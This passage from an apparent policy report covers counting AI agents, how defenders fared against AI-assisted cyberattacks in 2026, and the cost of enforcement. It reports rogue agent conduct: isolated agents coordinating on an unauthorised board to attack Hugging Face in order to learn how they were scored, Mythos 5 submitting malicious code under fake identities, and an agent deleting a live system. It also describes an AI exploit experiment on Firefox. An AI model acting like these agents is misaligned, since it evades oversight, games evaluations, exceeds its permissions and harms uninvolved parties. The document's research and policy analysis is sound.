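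Staufer and colleagues deliberately left out specialised agents, toolkits for programmers, and agents that companies use only internally. They also don't include OpenClaw, which became popular a few weeks after their cutoff at the end of 2025. Microsoft Copilot Studio, which lets businesses make their own agents, counts as one entry regardless of how many agents its customers have made. Another catalogue, AIAgentsList.com, has more than 600 entries, so even the number of products depends heavily on the criteria for inclusion.

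Nearly all 30 products rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those three companies' records could help in counting running agents, covering most of the sessions on the best-known ones.

### Scanning for exposed agents

Researchers can look for some installations by sending a short message to every address on the public internet and recording which ones reply the way a particular program would. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but some owners open it to the internet to reach it from elsewhere. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of exposed copies rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week in late January 2026.

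Later counts differ widely. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. By 12 February its figure had passed 135,000, a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day, according to Constantinescu (2026), *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. Because the jump was so sudden, it probably has more to do with the scanning than with new users.

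CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports 63,070 exposed copies of OpenClaw on 31 March, based on a search of Censys data. It concludes that exposure had fallen by about 53 percent since February, but the February figure came from a different company's scans. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 exposed copies in late March, about eight times as many, which would mean that exposure had risen since February.

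Scans stop counting an agent when its owner closes the connection, although the agent may keep running. Many owners reportedly reach their agents through a private tunnel, which also hides the agents from scanners. Scans therefore mostly find agents with careless owners, and people who run agents for criminal purposes have good reason to be careful.

The length of the scanning period also changes the total. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet almost every day for a year for Ollama, a free program that people use to run open-weight models on their own machines. They found 152,137 addresses over the year but only 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses were each seen on only one day. Machines can change addresses, so the yearly total probably counts some machines several times. The addresses belong to model servers, many of which may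 never have run an agent.

Servers that give agents tools, such as access to email or a command line, are just as hard to count. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites one figure of more than 21,000 publicly reachable servers and another of 67,057 registry entries. In its own scans, 41.6 percent of confirmed servers had disappeared about three days later.

### Web traffic and downloads

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of its customers' traffic now comes from automated programs. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed all of the automated traffic, then 57.4 percent of the total, to agents.

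Most of this traffic does not come from agents. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, 52 percent of requests from crawlers (programs that collect web pages) in June 2026 were for training AI models, and over 36 percent came from crawlers that combine training, search and agent use. Everything else made up less than 12 percent. PPC Land reports a training share of 50.6 percent in early June. But agent traffic is growing fast. Cloudflare found in its review of 2025 that crawling in response to users' requests increased more than 15-fold that year.

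Even an accurate measure of agent traffic would not give the number of agents, because one agent may open thousands of web pages while another only edits files. Some agent traffic also looks human. Six of the 30 products in the 2025 Index sent requests that appeared to come from a person using Chrome.

Download counts can be too high or too low. A company's automated tests may download the same scaffold hundreds of times a day, while someone else may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. Developers' user figures are better, but they don't include modified copies. Most of OpenCode's millions of users wouldn't appear in an internet scan, because the software runs on their own computers.

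### Looking for agents outside human control

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might find agents that have escaped human control. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 14 experts, and listed 12 traces that such agents might leave. They rated each trace by how feasible it would be to detect and how much it would reveal.

Conversation logs that users post online scored high on both. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used such logs to document hundreds of incidents of worrying AI behavior. Signs that an agent had copied itself to new servers would be just as informative but hard to find without a regulator's powers. Constant activity at superhuman speed scored low for detection value because it is easy to fake.

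Bollinger and colleagues are most confident in detecting agents by watching network traffic to the companies that run models. A typical agent calls its model at every step, so a server that contacts one of these companies day and night may be hosting an agent. Only a few cloud providers run the strongest models, which makes the traffic easier to watch. But if the model runs on the same machine as the scaffold, these calls never cross the internet. Bollinger and colleagues accept that investigators will have less evidence as agents move to local machines.

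Investigators' methods are designed to find individual agents, not to estimate how many exist. If investigators found 50 escaped agents, they might have found nearly all of them or one in a thousand, and they could not tell which without knowing what share their methods miss.

### Making agents countable

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to make agents easier to oversee: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would let a website recognize an agent and could link to details such as its underlying model and the person responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and others, 2024) suggests giving each running instance, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as every Boeing 747 has its own registration. If a registry linked these identifiers to operators, regulators could count both the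 running instances and their operators.

Companies have built part of such a system. A provider can sign an agent's web requests with a secret key, and the website can check the signature against a public key the provider has published. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the 2025 Index that signed its requests this way. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a programme for recognising signed agents, and the company's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced tools that help site owners manage visits from personal agents. But the signature identifies only the platform, so a site owner might learn that a request came from an OpenAI agent without learning which customer sent the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that because websites receive requests from intermediaries, site owners can no longer see who is behind them.

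Activity logs would record what an agent received and did. A provider could use them to report how many agents and customers were active each day without revealing what they were working on. But the logs might contain private emails and files. Chan and colleagues warn that the measures they propose could threaten privacy and concentrate power with whoever holds the information.

The European Union plans a public database of high-risk AI systems, but many general agents may never appear in it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, which carry most of the Act's obligations. The EU has also delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Even then, the database would list the systems that providers register, but not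 how many copies are running.

Governments could also require hosting companies to check their customers' identities and report how many agents they run. Xu and colleagues' results suggest this would reach many operators, since the five networks with the largest numbers of exposed Ollama servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Relying on operators would probably achieve less, since for each of five known security flaws, fewer than 3 percent of the affected addresses later switched to a fixed version of the software.

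All of these measures depend on providers signing requests, operators registering, or whoever runs the agent keeping honest logs. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can ignore all of this, and has no hosting company to report them.

Chan and colleagues looked to the companies that supply agents like these with computing power, tools and other services. A bank, for example, could refuse to deal with agents that had no identifier. This would give honest owners a reason to register, but a dishonest owner could make an agent look like a person using a browser. Browser Use, one of the products in the Index, is already marketed as able to get past systems that block bots. A count based on identifiers would therefore mostly cover the agents that enforcers worry about least. Identifiers would still reduce the unexplained traffic that enforcers had to examine.

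### What it would take to count builders

An estimate of how many actors can build general AI agents has to set a minimum level of ability, such as being able to keep an agent working for a day on a model at least as good as GLM-5.3. Without one, the count could range from the one or two dozen organisations that train frontier models to the hundreds of millions of people with a chatbot account. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62 percent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, which could mean anything from one employee's trial to thousands of agents in daily use.

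Researchers would then have to work out which accounts belong to the same builder. One reseller can hold thousands of fraudulent accounts, while a large firm may use a single account for all its staff. Model providers, hosting companies and firms that rent out chips would need to compare their customer lists, preferably with people's names hidden.

The overlap between two lists can also help researchers estimate how many builders are on neither. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one list has n₁ builders, a second has n₂, and m builders are on both, the estimated total is:

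N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose hosting companies list 40,000 builders, payment records show 10,000, and 2,000 appear in both. The estimated total is 200,000, of whom 152,000 are on neither list. This estimate assumes that being on one list does not affect a builder's chance of being on the other. But builders who avoid hosting companies probably avoid traceable payments too, which would make the true number higher.

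Anonymous surveys could reach some builders who work in private, but they would have to be very large. If one adult in 10,000 ran a strong model at home, a survey of 10,000 adults would find one on average and would have a 37 percent chance of finding none. Criminals would also have little reason to answer truthfully. Researchers could estimate a rough upper limit on the number of private builders from sales of computers with enough memory to hold a large model, as long as they included second-hand and self-assembled machines.

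None of these sources would reveal how many insiders could use a leading developer's unreleased models for their own purposes. Researchers would need the developer's records of who has access to estimate this.

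## Whether defenders kept ahead of attackers in 2026

If defenders could stay ahead of every builder, they would not need to know how many builders there are. Drexler's argument depends on defenders staying ahead, and 2026 was its first real test. In April, a small group of organisations gained access to an AI model that was far better at hacking than any available to the public. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that was about as good at building exploits. Cyberattacks are easier to count than most harms from AI, although the counts for 2026 measure different things.

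### The head start

Defenders' head start began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it to its Glasswing partners. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, Anthropic said the model could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. The plan was for defenders to find and fix these flaws before attackers had a similar model. Defenders had about 20 weeks before the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights.

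The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. Before Mythos, the highest monthly total of serious published flaws in Epoch AI's records was about 490. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's probably includes many flaws that nobody has published yet. The number of published flaws also rose steeply over the summer. Epoch AI thinks AI almost certainly caused some of the increase by making flaws easier to find, but says more people may also have been looking for them.

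Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker writes a fix and users install it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates by September. The project that maintains the core of Linux fixed more than 1,000 flaws in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). GLM-5.3 was already public by then, so defenders had begun a very large number of repairs during their head start but had not finished them. It is much less clear how many users had installed the fixes.

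The partners kept an advantage over other defenders. According to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), by June Anthropic had given selected defenders and makers of critical software a stronger model, Mythos 5. A company outside the programme could benefit from fixes to software it bought, but it could not use Mythos to check software it had written itself. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the restrictions are excessive and will probably harm security in the long run.

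### The Firefox experiment

Users are exposed between the day a fix becomes public and the day it reaches their computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could use GLM-5.3 to exploit this gap. The target was Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The model had up to 48 hours for each Firefox version and worked offline, with only the information public when that version came out.

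GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions that came out between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, it built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing power. No provider blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

The $1,000 leaves out most of what the researchers spent. Preparing and running the Firefox tests cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 per version, which a criminal gang could afford but most hobbyists could not. But anyone who obtained a copy of the finished setup would pay only the $1,000. The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying to compromise Google's Chrome and failed. They warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

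Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. They also helped defenders by reporting an unpublished flaw to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October. Their main advice is to release fixes faster. If a fix is public for seven days before users get it, and an attacker needs two days to develop an exploit, the attacker has five days to use it. Cutting the seven days to two would leave the attacker no time, and the software maker would not need a better AI model to do this.

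### The record of real attacks

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident (Edelman, *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). But on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The same day, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that security companies were seeing a rise too.

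Other records also suggest an increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives figures for breaches reported to Japan's privacy regulator. Newsweek reported on 5 December that the FBI had warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI.

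| Record | What it covers | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and Ipsos polls | American adults who had a cyber incident | June to September | No detectable rise |
| NCSC | AI-assisted attacks | Since September | "Marked rise", without a figure |
| Japan's privacy regulator | Reported breaches through unauthorised access | Spring to 16 October | From under 200 a month to 830 in 16 days |
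| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Published reports of AI-assisted attacks | 2025 to 17 November 2026 | From 80 to 177 |
| FBI | AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure | Since at least October | Warning, without a figure |

The dates explain much of the apparent disagreement. The second poll took place in September, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few weeks and the rise the NCSC reported was just beginning. A poll in December might produce a different result.

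The polls also cover individuals, who may never notice a break-in at a company. Such polls can miss modest increases. If each poll had 1,000 respondents and 5 percent had experienced an incident in June, the share would have to rise by about two percentage points, or 40 percent, before researchers could be confident of a change. In a spring survey of 4,682 American adults, Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17 percent had lost money to a scam and about nine in ten had encountered a cyberattack or attempted scam. A poll that asked whether people had ever encountered one could hardly show an increase, because most would already say yes.

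On 3 November, the NCSC said that experts had not yet seen attacks on software flaws rise in line with the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later, it reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The statements can both be true, because a gang that switches from older tools to AI agents adds to the number of AI-assisted attacks without adding to the total. Some victims may also have taken weeks to discover that attackers had got in.

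Japan's figures are the best evidence that the total number of breaches rose, since they include breaches that did not involve AI. The daily rate of reports in early October was about eight times the highest rate in spring. But a report may come long after the breach, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

At the pace up to mid-November, *AI Hacking Incidents* would list about 200 attacks for 2026, two and a half times as many as in 2025. The site warns that it counts only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, and AI attacks probably got more attention in 2026. The share of entries in which AI reportedly did some of the attack itself is a more useful measure. It rose from 16 percent (13 of 80) in 2025 to 45 percent (79 of 177) in 2026. More publicity alone would not raise this share, unless journalists preferred to write about the more autonomous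 attacks.

Deciding what counts as an AI attack can be hard. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking an AI tool that belonged to the exchange. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps in the attack needed no AI.

### Which defences failed

The attackers the NCSC described used agent software that security testers had built to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. They ran it on cheap open models, or on closed models through illegally resold access. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. But the NCSC said that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, that defenders could easily detect them, and that standard security practice would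 have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

One campaign shows how cheaply attackers can search for neglected systems. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks, starting on 25 September. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker used DeepSeek and Claude models and paid about $5,000 for tokens, or roughly $50 per breach. At that price, the hacker could afford to fail against more than nine in ten targets.

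Organizations were already slow to fix software flaws before GLM-5.3 existed. Clyde & Co cite Verizon's 2026 report on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of cases and with stolen credentials in 13 percent. The autumn attacks mostly exploited poor basic security, so they show that some defenders were behind attackers, but not that attackers had overtaken the best-equipped defenders.

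Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because organisations can't yet rely on AI systems to defend networks without human help. Kobie (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, that some incident response firms could not keep up with the rise in attacks, although others disagreed.

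### Lambert's reassessment

In early October, before most of this evidence appeared, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little seemed to have changed in the month since its weights came out. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but only by speeding up an existing trend. He was responding to people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

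Lambert qualified his claim on 30 October, after a rush of disclosures of serious flaws that some people called "Black October". He largely stood by it but was nervous about it, and noted that he was not a security expert. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for a change that would force the software industry into expensive new ways of working, and thought he should have given more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. But he pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. Someone who could exploit Firefox, for example, would still have to set up a malicious website.

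His original comparison is also weak because GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent 20 weeks using Mythos, whereas a leak in April would have exposed software that still had all the flaws they went on to fix. A quiet September could therefore mean that the head start worked, not that it was unnecessary. But a leak would also have given Mythos to defenders outside Glasswing, and the high running costs Lambert estimated would have held back some attackers, so the events of 2026 aren't enough to determine what would have happened.

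### Attacks by leading companies' own agents

The year's best-known rogue agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July, belonged to OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

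Hugging Face fended off the attack with help from GLM-5.2, an older open model, even though the attacking agents came from a leading developer. Hugging Face may have succeeded because it knew its own systems better than the agents did. This is only one case, however, and the agents had already got in.

Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code to a real software project during an AISI test in July. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents in October in which agents being evaluated by another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. The agents did not reach any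 private data.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames these incidents on faulty test environments, which years-old security standards could have prevented. Better isolation would probably have stopped most of the incidents, but it would not have made the models less willing to attack. When AISI replayed its scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall.

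Fewer builders would not necessarily mean fewer incidents of this kind, because the number of incidents depends on how many agents each company runs and how well it contains them. If a treaty left only three developers in the world, each could still test thousands of agents at once. *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026) argued that competition pushes these companies to keep growing and scaling, which is a poor fit for fast technological change. The programmer antirez thinks the leading companies are also more dangerous than open releases in another way, because a single malicious employee with access could leak a model that no outsider had been able to study. Enforcers at least know where to find such companies, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November.

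### How far the evidence applies to other harms

Most cyberattacks do limited damage, and they are frequent enough for governments to follow the trend and respond. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that it is therefore reasonable to wait for evidence before restricting open models over criminal hacking. It rejects waiting for evidence of a superintelligent AI takeover, because such a system would try to hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

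Waiting is also dangerous with engineered pathogens, because there might be no small attacks first to serve as a warning. Even a clear win or loss for defenders in cybersecurity would be weak evidence about biology, where treatments spread more slowly than software fixes and attackers need a laboratory.

The most widely applicable finding may be that many organisations responded slowly. In autumn 2026, attackers succeeded mainly by exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. If many organisations don't install inexpensive fixes, governments should not assume that hospitals will buy protective equipment before a pandemic starts.

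### What data would decide the matter

Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report AI incidents. To show whether defenders are keeping ahead, each report would need to include the date the attackers got in, the model they used, if known, and whether a fix for the flaw already existed. Regulators would also need to count attacks that did not involve AI, so that they could tell whether attacks were increasing or attackers were just switching to AI.

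It would be especially useful to know how long a fix, if any, had been available before each successful attack. If most attacks exploited flaws with fixes more than a month old, governments should spend money on getting organisations to install them. If most came within days of a fix becoming public, as in the Firefox experiment, software makers should release fixes faster. If most used flaws that defenders had not found, defenders would need better models or a longer head start. The NCSC's account of the autumn suggests that basic neglect was the main problem, but the NCSC did not publish figures.

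Defenders may already be facing their next test. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI has built, although AISI had not planted a flaw for them to find. AISI found that earlier open models caught up in four to seven months. If that happens again, defenders have until some time between April and July 2027 before open models can do the same. Regulators who start collecting these reports now would have several months of data from before then to compare with later data.

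## How the work of enforcement grows with the number of builders

Regulators could require companies to report AI incidents, because they know who most of the companies are. Supervising everyone who can run a general agent would be much harder. The difficulty depends mainly on whether enforcers can work through a few large organisations or have to watch individuals.

### Who there is to watch

Enforcers could work at four tiers:

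| Tier | Rough number of subjects | What an inspector could observe | What an inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and frontier laboratories | About 190 states, one to two dozen laboratories | Large sites and their power supply, chip purchases, training runs, records of the laboratory's own agents | Secret projects, better algorithms, insiders, stolen weights |
| Data centres and cloud providers | Thousands of sites, or up to a million if small clusters count | Number of chips, who rents them, traffic between sites | What customers' agents are doing, training runs split between providers |
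| Firms that host or adapt models | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Customers' identities, payments, requests, retraining of models | False identities, requests that look harmless, agents that go wrong inside an honest firm |
| Individuals with their own hardware | Millions, perhaps 100 million in future | Hardware sales, internet traffic, electricity use, crimes | Almost everything the agent does on the machine |

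The counts for firms and individuals are guesses, and the count for data centres depends on the size threshold. The world's AI chips are equivalent to 17.1 million H100s. That would be enough for about 22,500 clusters of 758 H100 equivalents, the American limit for remote access, or about a million clusters of 17, just enough to come under the draft treaty to halt stronger AI. The true numbers are lower because the largest companies keep many thousands of chips on one site.

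Kryś and colleagues note that the largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Sites of that size are hard to hide. A machine with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

Firms are easy to find, but their agents can still surprise an inspector. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An inspector who had approved the model beforehand would probably not have foreseen this.

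It can also be unclear who should be responsible for such an agent, since one company may supply the model, another may supply the agent, and a third may deploy it. In the European Union, national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division and could delay action, and that governments are struggling to pay for the expertise they need.

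### Nuclear inspection as a yardstick

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024, it applied these checks in 190 states and supervised 1,388 facilities and other locations. Its staff spent 14,777 days in the field. The agency also had 1,359 cameras, as well as instruments that sent data automatically from 167 facilities. The IAEA says about 275 of the roughly 870 people in its safeguards department are inspectors. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to verification in 2026, or 39 percent of the operating budget.

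That comes to about five sites per inspector, 11 days in the field per site and €123,000 per site each year. If AI sites needed the same effort, enforcement would take:

| Subjects | Inspectors | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sites of frontier laboratories | 20 | €12 million |
| 22,500 clusters of 758 chips | 4,500 | €2.8 billion |
| 1 million clusters of 17 chips | 198,000 | €123 billion |
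| 100 million home computers | 20 million | €12 trillion |

These figures give only a sense of scale, since checking a home computer would take far less work than checking a nuclear plant. But even at a hundredth of the cost per subject, inspecting 100 million machines would cost about 700 times as much as nuclear verification does now.

The IAEA's experience also shows how much inspectors can miss when they watch only states. In 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 190 states. For another 92, it could confirm the peaceful use only of material that governments had declared. In 61 of these, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material. The other 31 had not brought into force an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 15 states that still had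 an outdated agreement meant for countries with little nuclear material.

The IAEA checks only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. These include the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based. Under a similar arrangement for AI, inspectors would have less access in these two countries than in most others, even though they would need it more there.

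States can also withdraw their consent. The IAEA had no access to North Korea's nuclear sites in 2024. In June 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had stopped all field inspections in Iran in February. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that the agency had been unable to inspect the sites hit in the previous year's war. Euronews' *IAEA chief* (2026) reported that the agency's head insisted later that month that inspections of Iran's enrichment sites were "going to happen".

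AI would be harder to inspect than uranium for two reasons. Someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing, and an agent can do a lot of damage between two visits. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that occasional checks are not enough for regulators to oversee agents. Inspectors of AI sites would therefore have to rely more on continuous records, like those from the IAEA's cameras and automatic instruments, than on visits.

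### Bank reporting as a yardstick

Governments require banks to watch their customers and report anything suspicious, rather than watching every account themselves. They could require AI hosting companies to watch and report on their customers in the same way.

Banking shows how large such a system can become. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury's financial crime agency, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000. About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers take part, and officials searched the data more than 63.9 million times.

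The FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 800 reports. Other agencies also use the reports, though, and a report may become useful only years later. Of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened, 11.7 percent began with a filing, but in 88.6 percent the main suspect already appeared in one. The system therefore seems better at helping investigators follow up on a suspect than at finding one.

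Records held by AI hosts would probably be useful in the same way. After a break-in, police could ask hosts which customers' agents had contacted the victim's network, without needing a copy of everyone's records. American investigators can already send suspects' names to banks and ask for matching accounts. In 2025, they made 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 people, and nearly 14,000 institutions returned 64,259 matches.

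Banks also have a reason to report too much. They risk a fine if they miss a criminal, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that year. American law protects them from lawsuits by customers they report. AI hosts under similar rules would probably report many harmless customers.

Criminals sometimes split a large cash deposit into smaller ones to stay below the reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run between cloud providers. Over time, inflation pushes more ordinary payments above a fixed cash limit, while better algorithms allow increasingly capable models to be trained below a fixed limit on computation.

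Hosting companies are not ready for this role. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on checking customers and monitoring workloads was moving too slowly. Bollinger and colleagues found that the cloud and model providers best able to observe agents were not the organisations looking for AI safety risks.

### Why harmless builders cause false alarms

Suppose that 100 million people and firms run agents and that 1,000 of them are rogue operators. A test catches 99 percent of the rogue operators and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others. It flags:

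- 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 rogue operators
- 0.001 × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000 harmless ones

Only about 1 percent of the people it flags are rogue, although the test itself is very accurate. In general, if a share r of operators are rogue, and the test catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the chance that a flagged operator is rogue is:

s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Here r is one in 100,000, so f has to be extremely small before most alarms are true.

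Enforcers could check the flagged operators a second time. Suppose the second check catches 95 percent of the rogue operators who reach it. The result then depends heavily on whether it uses new evidence:

| Stage | Rogue operators flagged | Harmless operators flagged | Chance that a flagged operator is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 990 | 100,000 | 1 percent |
| Second check with new evidence, wrongly flagging 1 percent | 940 | 1,000 | 48 percent |
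| Second check with much the same evidence, wrongly flagging 30 percent | 940 | 30,000 | 3 percent |

For example, a test might flag people for heavy, round-the-clock traffic to a model provider. Checking whether their agents had contacted the victims of recent attacks would then add much more information than looking at their electricity use, because anyone who runs many agents uses a lot of electricity.

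If each second check took four hours, 101,000 of them would require about 225 full-time investigators, fewer than the IAEA has inspectors. But enforcers would miss about 60 of the 1,000 rogue operators instead of 10. They would also have investigated 100,000 innocent people, 1,000 of whom would still be under suspicion.

More harmless builders mean more false alarms, even if the number of rogue builders stays the same. With a billion operators, the first test would flag a million harmless people and only 990 rogue ones. Applied to 22,500 clusters of chips, the same test would raise about 22 false alarms, few enough for inspectors to visit every flagged site.

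A real test would probably perform worse. If half the rogue operators learned to avoid the signs it relied on, it would catch 495 of them and still flag just as many harmless people. Repeating it every month could produce 1.2 million false alarms a year if the errors were random. If the test kept flagging the same people, investigators could clear them once and ignore later alarms, but someone they had cleared could then turn rogue unnoticed. No one has a test that is known to be this accurate. Bollinger and colleagues could not try their methods on real cases because in June 2026 they knew of no confirmed ones.

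### What changes when the subject is a private person

A hundred thousand false alarms a year would equal only about 2 percent of the number of suspicious activity reports that American institutions already file. Governments could handle the paperwork, but following up on the alarms would be difficult.

When a bank's software flags a payment, staff can check the bank's own records. A hosting company can check a customer's requests, and its terms of service can require customers to accept this. States agree to inspections by treaty, and companies can agree to them as a condition of a licence. Someone running a downloaded model at home has made no such agreement and may not have broken any law. To find out what the agent is doing, officers would usually have to search the computer, and often the home too.

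American law protects the home more strongly than it protects bank records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that federal agents had carried out a search, and needed a warrant, when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect the heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. A scheme that looked for home AI machines by their heat would face the same objection.

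Electricity records are less protected. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that a city in Illinois was conducting a search when it recorded every home's electricity use at 15-minute intervals. The court found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. But it warned that it might decide differently if the police had easier access to the data, which they would need to look for AI machines.

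The leading European case is *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2021. Campaigners and journalists had challenged the British government's bulk interception of internet traffic after Edward Snowden revealed its scale. The court did not ban bulk interception, but it found that the British system violated the right to privacy for three reasons:

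1. A minister, not an independent body, had authorised the interception.
2. Applications for warrants did not state the categories of search terms that analysts would use.
3. Analysts did not need prior internal approval to use search terms linked to a particular person.

The court required safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the start, supervision while the system was running and a review afterwards. A government could therefore lawfully scan network traffic for signs of rogue agents in some circumstances. But the case was about intercepting messages as they passed through cables, mainly for foreign intelligence. Routinely searching the contents of citizens' own computers would go much further.

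If police searched everyone the first test flagged, they would search about 100 innocent people for each rogue operator. Courts do not set an exact probability for a search warrant, but one in a hundred is far too low. After a good second check, the odds that a suspect was a rogue operator would be nearly even, and a judge might approve a search if the suspected harm was serious. Police would still need a lawful way to collect the evidence for the second check.

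### The work under each view

The four views put this work at different tiers, so extra builders affect them differently:

| View | Whom enforcers mainly watch | Effect of ten times as many harmless builders |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger services can outmatch rogue agents | Likely targets, and anyone who could pose a serious physical threat | Little extra work |
| Many builders require surveillance of everyone | The whole population | No more people to watch, but up to ten times as many false alarms about agents |
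| Governments can keep the number of builders small | Frontier laboratories and owners of chips | Little extra work until the threshold has to fall |
| Society should adapt | People suspected of a crime | Little extra work |

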